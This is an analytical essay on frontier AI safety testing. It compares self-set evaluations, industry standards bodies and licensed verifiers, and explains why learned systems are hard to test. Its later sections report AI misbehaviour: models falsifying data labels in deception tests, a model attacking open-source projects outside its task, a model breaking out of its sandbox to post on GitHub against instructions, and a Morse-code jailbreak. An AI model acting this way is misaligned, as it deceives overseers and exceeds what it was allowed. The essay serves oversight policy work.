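Governments can let companies choose their own tests and still regulate how they manage risk, an approach called management-based regulation. The law requires a company to identify its risks, plan how to control them, follow the plan and keep records, but lets the company decide what goes into the plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that this suits industries where companies differ too much for one prescribed technique and regulators cannot easily measure the outcome they care about. Advanced AI fits both conditions fairly well, because models and safeguards vary between companies and a regulator cannot count the catastrophes that a good test prevented.

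The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice lets developers set their own evaluation methods. A developer that signs the Code writes a safety framework and shares it with the Commission's AI Office. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, tests its model against them and decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. It explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on the model.

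The Code's quality criteria, such as reproducibility, restrict these choices but leave them to the developer. In the pathogen case, the AI Office could object that 20 novices were too few or that the testers had left the safeguards on. The Code sets no official limit, so the Office could not fail the model for exceeding one.

A result for Mythos 5.1 shows how much discretion this leaves. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the EU Code and California's SB 53 sorts risks into tiers. In a test of whether the model could run a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range for the Tier 2 threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

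Both reasons are plausible, since simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones. But a developer has a great deal of freedom if it can declare its own test uninformative after a worrying result. An official method could reduce that freedom by specifying beforehand which results count as inconclusive and what the company must do next. Management-based rules could require the company's own plan to specify the same things. Anthropic did disclose the score and its reasons, so a regulator could challenge them.

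American industry groups wanted a looser arrangement when NTIA consulted on AI accountability, before most of today's rules existed. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites their comments. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, asked the government to let industry assess itself rather than impose uniform outside assessments. The Developers Alliance wanted voluntary accountability measures and self-assessment of risks. TechNet, a technology trade group, called mandatory independent audits premature, and OpenAI argued that voluntary commitments should be enough for issues such as pre-release testing. Others pointed to a lack of accepted standards and to cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put at hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit.

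NTIA acknowledged these objections but favoured requiring independent evaluations where the risk warranted them, to check false claims and encourage better testing. It thought measures such as shared audit standards and limits on what auditors may ask for could contain the cost. The cost objection is stronger for a small business than for a company that trains frontier models. The lack of standards was a fair reason to delay audits in 2024, but it is also a reason to write standards. Industry was also divided, and NTIA cites Anthropic as supporting red-teaming for foundation models that might have dangerous abilities.

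In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) argues that AI standards should generally come from flexible processes with many participants and will probably differ between industries. He cites advice from Australia's Productivity Commission to regulate outcomes where possible, because rules about a specific technology can quickly become outdated. Yoo reports that the Australian government moved away from mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in December 2025. It changed direction for frontier AI in November 2026, when it announced the planned law that Piper Alderman describes. Yoo's argument counts against a single official test for every use of AI, but it does not support letting developers decide alone, because customers, researchers and other groups would also take part.

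### What developers disclose

Management-based regulation works only if someone outside the company can see the process. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Four worked in industry and one at a university. Those in industry said their companies based real decisions on internal evaluations rather than published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on red-teaming, records of how people used the product, and complaints and other feedback.

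Some of this evidence supports the developers. One participant described internal evaluation as an ecosystem that constantly adapts, whereas four of the five had not updated their published benchmarks since releasing them and had no plans to. Authors often could not find out whether anyone was using their benchmarks, so they had little reason to update them. A public body that made a published benchmark its official method could easily choose one that nobody maintained.

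Li and colleagues also report that internal evaluations are "rarely shared or externally scrutinized", a conclusion they base partly on earlier research on people who use benchmarks. Their five interviews cannot show how common the problem is, particularly as they recruited participants through their own contacts and social media. The participants worked on subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health, so their experience may not apply to tests for weapons or cyber attacks.

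*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often publish little detail about their evaluations. The study examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 sources published after release, most of them from independent evaluators. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data. A subject scored 0 if a report left it out and 3 if the report gave enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and independent evaluations averaged 2.64.

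The gap probably overstates the difference in diligence. A developer scored 0 for each subject it ignored, while many of the independent sources were sampled because they had turned up in a search for one of these subjects. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, which is weak evidence of the test's quality. The study left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK institute because those evaluations covered other risks, such as biosecurity. Anthropic averaged only 0.51 in the study, yet its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, many of them about dangerous abilities.

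The changes over time are harder to explain away. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although companies had already shown they could do it. Meta reported detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten representatives of model developers. One said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment to avoid looking bad.

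Interviewees told Reuel and colleagues that there are no good methods for evaluating many social impacts and that some organisations lack the staff to invent them. Developers also need to keep test questions secret, and a participant in Li and colleagues' study said that a question is valid only until someone shares it.

Selective disclosure, which the Canadian institute favours, would meet that need without hiding the whole method. Anthropic's card gives the scoring scale, the scores it considers notable and some results that cast doubt on its own tests, without publishing the dangerous tasks. Li and colleagues ask companies for such high-level descriptions. A law could require these descriptions and still let each developer choose its tests. Reuel and colleagues found that only developers can reliably report some facts, such as where training data came from and how much labour went into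 it, so outside evaluators need this disclosure regardless of who sets the method.

### Changes to a company's own rules

A developer that writes its own framework can also revise it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

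Anthropic's defenders can argue that a pause by one developer might do little for safety if less careful rivals carry on. The company's first risk report under the new policy accordingly relates its own measures to its recommendations for the whole industry. The argument is serious, but it also shows the limits of a voluntary framework, because the original pledge was supposed to withstand pressures such as competition.

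Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons (CB-2), and to the rules on redaction and on how the company reviews its risk reports. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, the earlier CB-2 wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, the threshold depends on whether a model could take the place of a world-leading specialist.

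The difference could matter for a model like Mythos 5.1. If it saves experts meaningful time, as the biologists' median score suggests, it has arguably helped such a team without replacing a specialist. The new wording may still be better, because "help" is vague and even a search engine helps experts. A threshold based on replacing scarce people may come closer to the actual danger. Anthropic's extra biology safeguards also reduced the immediate effect of the choice of wording.

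Official bodies revise their standards too, and a framework that never changed would soon test for the wrong things. But a developer can revise a threshold when it already knows how its next model performs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, which at least makes such revisions visible. Developers could go further by reporting the next model's results under both the old and new wording of a threshold, much as Anthropic did for its virology test.

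## The case for shared arrangements

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else, but it also gains most from a reassuring result. Supporters of shared arrangements want to use developers' knowledge without letting developers make the final decisions. Some would set up a standards body that the industry pays for and a government supervises. Others would have governments license private verifiers that use their own test methods. Governments could also write the tests that need secret data and leave the others to companies or independent groups.

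### An industry-funded standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body for the most capable models. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, a leading developer. His template was FINRA, which is funded by US brokerage firms and polices them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

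The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and qualifying scores to decide which models it covers. Any model that reached those scores would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Other models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. Developers would share Frontier-class models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would write the test procedures and, where national security was at stake, run the tests with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. It would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

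Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the procedure had proved effective and robust, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the US market. The body would start by writing the tests in consultation with developers, then build enough expertise to write held-out tests, which developers never see and so cannot train their models on. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and retire any that had become too easy.

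There is a practical reason for this order, since a body that excluded the developers' experts at the start might write a weak pathogen test. But consultation lets developers shape a test that they will later have to pass. Hassabis sets no date for ending the consultation and does not specify who would judge that the procedure had become robust. If the companies that fund the body had a say in that judgement, they could delay the requirement to pass.

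Thirty days is about twice the two weeks that METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. It is enough time to test a model with written questions, but a study in which novices work in a laboratory could easily take longer. The body would have to run such studies on earlier versions of the model or accept weaker evidence.

The rule on which models count as frontier-class may weaken over time, because Hassabis wants the body to keep updating the benchmarks as AI improves. If the qualifying scores rise, a model that needed testing in 2026 might be exempt in 2028, although it would help a novice just as much. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis warned that open-source models could have dangerous cyber abilities, and graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. The body could also set a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability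 and require a test for every model above it.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. Companies had reason to want it after a US export-control order in June froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. A standing body would at least give developers a known test and timetable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something stronger, a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models.

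### From a supervised body to a private one

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The administration then circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

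Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the order failed because it lacked support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government took further action.

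Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Amodei called publicly in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

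According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources for all the testing frontier models need. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect to include Meta and many open-source developers in the first round, though SAFA could cover them later if their models reached the threshold.

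SAFA would thus keep the industry's role in Hassabis's plan and drop the government's. Under his plan, a federal supervisor could have objected to a weak test, and deploying a model that failed would eventually have been illegal in the United States. Stan notes that nobody has specified what enforcement powers SAFA would have. If a member's model did badly on the pathogen test a week before release, SAFA might have nothing stronger than publicity or expulsion.

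SAFA could still improve on what exists. The three companies could agree on how to count novices, attempts and refusals much faster than Congress could pass a law, and their results would then be comparable. Certified auditors would be better than auditors who meet no standard. A later law could also adopt rules that SAFA had already tried out. Yet 李 relates that one person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing safety group, was sceptical and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to worries about risk.

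Competitors who agree on standards can also risk breaking competition law. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned of "moat digging", meaning the use of rules to keep rivals out. His concern is reasonable if a standards body's founders would decide which models need testing and how much the tests cost. A government supervisor could reduce this risk by reviewing the rules for their effect on smaller companies, which is one more reason to prefer Hassabis's version.

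Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. This would apply several evaluation methods to the same model. Rivals would look hard for faults but might also exaggerate them, and few developers would want to show a competitor an unreleased model, so an intermediary would probably have to run the tests.

Some of the same companies have made promises to governments abroad. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other AI companies joined Canada, France and four other countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to some independent testing and to developing and following common technical standards. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would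 enforce the promises.

The Dumfries House Principles for AI call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, attended a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to support the principles, which executives from six large technology companies also helped to launch.

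### Keeping industry money out of the specifications

Nguyen and colleagues wrote in July, when the White House still had the supervised version under review. Vinh Nguyen was formerly chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. With Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, they argue that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but that it should separate three functions and pay for each differently:

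- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. For the pathogen test, they might state how many novices to recruit, how hard to try to draw out the model's ability and how large an increase in success is acceptable. No money from AI companies should pay for this work.
- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software for running tests. Companies could fund it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators get comparable results.
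- **Evaluation** is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do it, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil and political rights.

The rule on money deals with influence that is hard to see. A company that funds the people who write a specification does not have to ask them for a lenient one, because they know their next budget depends on the company. FINRA tries to solve this by giving public members a majority on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues think board composition alone is too weak a protection because members' interests can shift.

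They do not identify a source of neutral funding. A government grant would expose the specification writers to political pressure, and a foundation would have to show that its wealth did not depend on AI companies. A small budget might be enough, since writing a specification costs far less than testing models at scale, but it would still have to pay for experts whom companies hire at very high salaries.

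Infrastructure is also hard to separate from specifications, because the harness, the software around a model during a test, determines which tools the model has, how much it can remember and how often it can retry. A company-funded harness that gave the model a poor search tool could produce a low score on the pathogen test even if the questions and the pass mark were sound. The specification would therefore have to include minimum requirements for the harness, and evaluators would have to be free to replace it.

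Two other parts of the plan address problems that official testers already have. Companies would sign multi-year agreements tying the funding they provide to access, including access to unreleased internal systems, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, without the government writing them. The body would publish unclassified ratings, give developers confidential findings and keep details of dangerous abilities classified.

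Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than a single model at a single time, and to state that its early results are provisional. This accurately reflects the state of the science, but it fits poorly with Hassabis's final stage. A rule that bars failing models from the US market requires a clear pass or fail, and a company whose large product launch was blocked by a provisional result would certainly challenge it. The body could start by reporting results without a pass mark, then add one for each risk once it could measure that risk well enough.

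### Verifiers that bring their own methods

Governments can approve several private bodies to check AI systems instead of building a single one. To be approved, each independent verification organisation (IVO) must show that it is competent and independent. Kalkar and colleagues survey the US laws and bills that use IVOs or similar auditors. They cite a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" even if AI development slowed down. The poll's wording does not specify who should write the standards, and the laws and bills differ on this.

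| Text | Status | Who writes the method, going by Kalkar and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026, voluntary for developers | The verifier, which must have documented methods to win state approval |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Left open; AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026, voluntary pilot | The state sets risk standards, and up to five verifiers assess systems against them |
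| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026, yearly audits from 2028 | Left open; auditors must be competent and financially independent |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Left largely to verifiers, which CAISI would license |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026, assessments every six months | CAISI would develop frameworks and standards, and licensed verifiers would assess developers |
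| White House Accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | The companies, which will meet to set standards |

California's SB 813 is the purest version of the idea. The state's Government Operations Agency assesses the organisations that do the testing and lets them choose the tests. These verifiers can compete to find better methods and change their tests without waiting for a legislature, and the state does not have to hire virologists and AI engineers to write its own.

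The state cannot avoid questions of method entirely, however. Suppose that one applicant for approval tests 20 novices in each group of its pathogen study and another tests 200. If the agency approves both, developers can choose the smaller study, which is cheaper and will probably miss the doubling in the earlier example. If it rejects the first applicant for testing too few people, it has set a minimum sample size for everyone. Licensing decisions would gradually add up to an official method, but the process would be less open than publishing a standard, which lets outsiders comment on a draft.

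Having many methods can also become a danger if developers are free to choose their verifier. In the earlier example, three independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and using all three made a miss very unlikely. If the developer can instead approach three such verifiers in turn and needs approval from only one, the chance that at least one misses the ability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. This can happen even if every verifier is honest. Kalkar and colleagues compare the verifiers' incentive to the one that credit rating agencies faced before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their business to another agency if they disliked a rating.

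Connecticut divides the job more carefully. The state sets the risk standards, which calls for public accountability, and verifiers measure systems against them, which calls for technical skill. If the standards were specific enough, all the verifiers would have to apply the same pass mark and could compete only on how well they measured. But the scheme is a voluntary pilot, and it concerns AI systems in use more than the underlying models, so it will provide little evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

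Ohio's HB 628, a bill from December 2025, would let verifiers choose which risks they assess, but the state could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. That condition would be a useful addition to the other laws, because a verifier that had paid for an expensive test would otherwise have a strong incentive to keep selling it after it was no longer adequate for newer models.

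The federal FRONTIER AI Act goes furthest towards combining an official method with private testing, since CAISI would develop both the standards and the evaluation frameworks. The Act would apply only to very large developers. Kalkar and colleagues discuss another proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress. According to their summary, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or loss of control that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that such rules let developers' priorities determine what evaluators look for and neglect smaller but much more common harms.

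### The accord and embedded evaluators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, contains the loosest version of outside checking. Meta and Nvidia joined even though their chief executives had opposed the draft order for a regulator. In the one-page accord, each company agrees to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

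Under the accord reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. Such an audit can catch carelessness without revealing that the company chose a bad test. In the pathogen case, an auditor could confirm that a filter blocks the requests it was built to block, and the company would have kept its promise even if no one had measured whether the model helps a novice.

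Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but her question is fair because the accord would let a company hire an auditor with no relevant qualifications.

The signatories accept that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law. On 4 October the president announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report should therefore appear around the start of February 2027.

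In September, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord by promising to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with privileges like those of employees. Amodei had proposed giving such evaluators permanent access so they could verify safety measures. An embedded evaluator could see a model during training and watch how the company chose its tests. METR could do neither with Claude Opus 5.5 because it worked only through an API.

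Good access does not give evaluators control over the method. An embedded evaluator might see that the company's pathogen study is too small but have no right to order a larger one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raised the question of who chooses the watchdogs, and the companies currently do. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings have already begun. They also cite research on the close social and professional ties between evaluators and developers' staff, who often think about AI risk in similar ways. Working in the same building every day would probably strengthen those ties.

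These problems have practical remedies. An outside body could appoint the evaluators for fixed terms, pay them from a common fund, and guarantee their right to publish findings once the company has removed dangerous or secret details. The evaluators could then use a method written by someone other than the company, and report whenever the company departs from it.

### A standards body above the verifiers

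Kalkar and colleagues want a standards-setting body to define the minimum requirements for an evaluation by an IVO, including approved testing methods, good practice in test design, report templates and acceptable ways to treat uncertainty. The requirements would grow as the science improved. If no reliable method existed for a question, the IVO would have to disclose that instead of inventing an answer.

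The verifier would still make many choices. Before testing began, it would record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needed, and it would have to justify any later change. Its report would separate planned test results from exploratory findings. For the pathogen test, these requirements would stop a verifier, or a developer pressuring one, from deciding after a bad result that the test had been inconclusive. A separate oversight body would check whether the verifier's evidence supported its choice of method, and would re-examine a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random.

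A shared arrangement gives each side of the dispute part of what it wants. Official rules would set minimum requirements, and experts close to the model could exceed them. The standards body could require the verifier to provide evidence that its methods for eliciting the model's best performance were strong enough, so the body would not have to predict which methods would work best for every future model.

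Under this design, a law would also require companies to pay into a pooled fund, and the fund's administrator, rather than the companies, would choose the verifier for each evaluation. The companies would have no part in running the fund. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they test. Each verifier would be approved only for particular kinds of work, so a specialist in classroom software could not certify a model's cyber abilities.

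Here Kalkar and colleagues disagree with Nguyen and colleagues, who would allow no industry money to fund the specifications. The pooled fund would support work on shared methods as well as evaluations. Which position is right depends on how money creates influence. If companies gain influence by threatening to stop paying, a compulsory fee removes most of the danger, because they cannot withhold it when they dislike a rule. If the danger is that an organisation comes to identify with the industry that supports it, a compulsory fee is not enough. The voluntary funding planned for SAFA would be open to both kinds of influence.

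The drawback of this design is its complexity. Besides the verifiers, it needs a standards body, an oversight body, a fund administrator, institutions to validate methods, an organisation to certify individual evaluators and an authority to settle disputes. Most of these do not exist for AI. Existing organisations could take on some of the roles, and Kalkar and colleagues would phase in the requirements, but developers will release many new models before the system is complete. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in a larger market for evaluation.

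They want that market to cover more than frontier models. An IVO would examine a particular use, such as screening job applicants, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. This approach makes sense for discrimination or unreliable advice, but it is less helpful for the pathogen test, where the most dangerous user will not be a customer with a stated purpose and an approved configuration. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a wide remit could also draw them away from the rarest and most severe risks.

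### Dividing the work by type of test

Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria, applied in two steps, for deciding who should write each test. A government institute can write a test alone, write it jointly with outside experts under contract, or pay an independent group to write it, and a developer can write its own.

Some criteria concern the risk, including how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the test needs classified information, how urgently people need the test, and whether its writer has an incentive to prevent the harm. Others concern the method, including how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, which technical skills it takes, and how easily an outsider can verify that the finished test works. The examples also cover how uncertain the risk is and how closely the method follows an established standard.

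The first step is to find out who could write the test. A university group without security clearance cannot write a test that needs secret data, and a government institute cannot write one without enough access to the model. The second step is to choose among the remaining candidates based on who would produce an effective test fastest and who is independent enough given the size of the danger. If the best-qualified candidate has a conflict of interest, the choice also depends on whether a public body could detect a bad test and how long that would take.

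Two tests at opposite ends of the range show how this works. The first is a secret version of the pathogen test, which uses classified data to find out whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The second has a software agent try to repair a fault in a program, then checks the repair and whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

| | Secret pathogen test | Software-agent test |
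|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Government weapons specialists, helped by experts in elicitation | Developers, security firms and academics |
| Classified data | Yes | Usually not needed |
| Access to the model | Very deep, including attacks on its safeguards | An ordinary connection is enough for most tasks |
| Can outsiders verify the test? | Only with clearance | Yes, by running it again |
| Best writer | A government institute | Independent groups and developers, with public checks |

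Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should write the test in-house, because the secret data rules out nearly all private candidates and the scale of the possible harm makes independence especially important. Nguyen and colleagues would disagree, since they want intelligence agencies to inform the tests without the government writing them. Their approach would keep the body that writes the tests at a distance from the security services, but it is difficult to see how anyone without clearance could write questions about a classified pathogen. To test the safeguards from the inside, an institute would also need the developer's cooperation, which the US and British institutes now get only by agreement.

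The answer changes if the pathogen test only measures whether a model helps novices with information that is already public. Nobody would need clearance, and the study would require biological knowledge more than deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues would then have public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can verify. "Biological risk" is therefore too broad a category to assign to one kind of institution.

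Their closest example to the software-agent test is a test of cyber misuse through a model's ordinary interface, for which they also recommend funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring developers to write verifiable tests. The same reasoning applies to the agent test, because expertise is widespread and an outsider can rerun the task and check whether the program works and which files the agent touched. Speed also matters a great deal. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped their test environments. A test that arrived after two years of committee work would therefore be of limited use.

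The developer could write the agent test tomorrow, but it is not independent. Because the test is easy to verify, a government could accept the developer's version and check it. It would help if developers registered their internal tests in advance, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest. A company that had to file the test, the pass mark and the grounds for calling a result inconclusive before running the test would lose much of the freedom that Anthropic had when it judged its influence-campaign test uninformative. An independent group could write a held-out set of similar tasks to check whether the company had trained its model for the registered ones.

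The criteria have no weights, so two officials could apply them honestly and reach different answers. An official who cares most about urgency would assign a new test to the developer, while one who cares most about incentives would wait for an institute to build the skills. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are not a precise formula, and they expect the right answer to change as new risks and methods appear. Someone therefore has to repeat the sorting, and the job should not go to a body such as SAFA, because its founders would decide which of their own tests they could keep.

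Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest dividing tests between countries. Institutes in countries with leading developers could write and run the tests that need the deepest access, and share the work with institutes elsewhere. This would avoid much duplication. It would also leave Britain dependent on Washington for some of its most important safety evidence, and the loss of access in September 2026 showed how quickly that evidence could stop.

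## Why learned systems are hard to test by a fixed method

All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to write a good test in advance and use it on the next model. This is possible for most engineered products. A pressure-relief valve, for example, has a specification, such as opening at 10 bar, and engineers know how it can fail: the spring weakens, the metal corrodes or dirt blocks the outlet. They can test for each fault. They also understand the physics well enough to expect that if a valve works at the hottest and coldest temperatures it will be exposed to, it will also work at those in between.

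An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so nobody has written that behaviour down. A developer can decide that its model must never explain how to build a bomb, but it cannot yet inspect the weights to confirm that the model never will, so it has to try many requests. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, cites a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a fault discovered only after release. Nobody could have inferred this from the model's refusals in English, because no theory predicts how a model that refuses a request in one format will respond to the same request in another. The paper concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability.

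The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, similarly contrasts AI with aerospace and medicine. Those fields have strong theories to show that a safety test is valid beyond the cases tested, and AI does not.

### What a clean result can prove

Testers can only sample a model's behaviour, and a sample can easily miss a rare failure. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, and it is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

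After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 failures if people used the model ten million times. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. A developer might be able to run that many short written questions, but not that many tasks that each take a software agent hours, and certainly not that many laboratory trials with human novices.

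The number of runs needed to detect a fault also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, used to test models for deception. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while its successor, Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000. At that rate, if Apollo had tested Astra with only 100 runs, which were ample for Sol, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels. It would be better for a standard to set the required upper bound on the failure rate and let the number of runs follow from that.

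The formula also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the behaviour being tested. If a tester repeats ten prompts 100 times each, the thousand runs provide good evidence about those ten prompts but very little about other prompts.

An official standards body could write rules on sample size without special knowledge of any model, because the same statistics apply to all models.

### Why tests differ from real use

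The 3/*n* bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Apollo ran the labelling task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra falsified nothing. That result gives an upper bound of 0.015 per cent. Without the explanation, the observed rate was more than ten times that bound. Both results can be correct, but the first would mislead anyone whose prompts left out the explanation.

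The AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), Astra attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the challenge. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent). The measured failure rate therefore depends on how clearly the test instructions are written, and real users will give both clear and careless instructions.

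Attackers make the average failure rate even less informative. A model might refuse 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful requests, but an attacker can search for the one that works and share it. The model can also change after the test. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that even small changes to an application built on a model can have unpredictable effects.

Long tasks can reveal behaviour that does not appear in short tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain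 it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so a ten-minute test would probably have shown no difference between them and this one.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is a good argument for monitoring models after testing, but a weaker one against official tests, because the tests that missed the problem were OpenAI's own.

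Independent evaluators have similar worries. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, the Stanford researcher who led the study of developers' disclosures, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test several interacting agents instead of one model.

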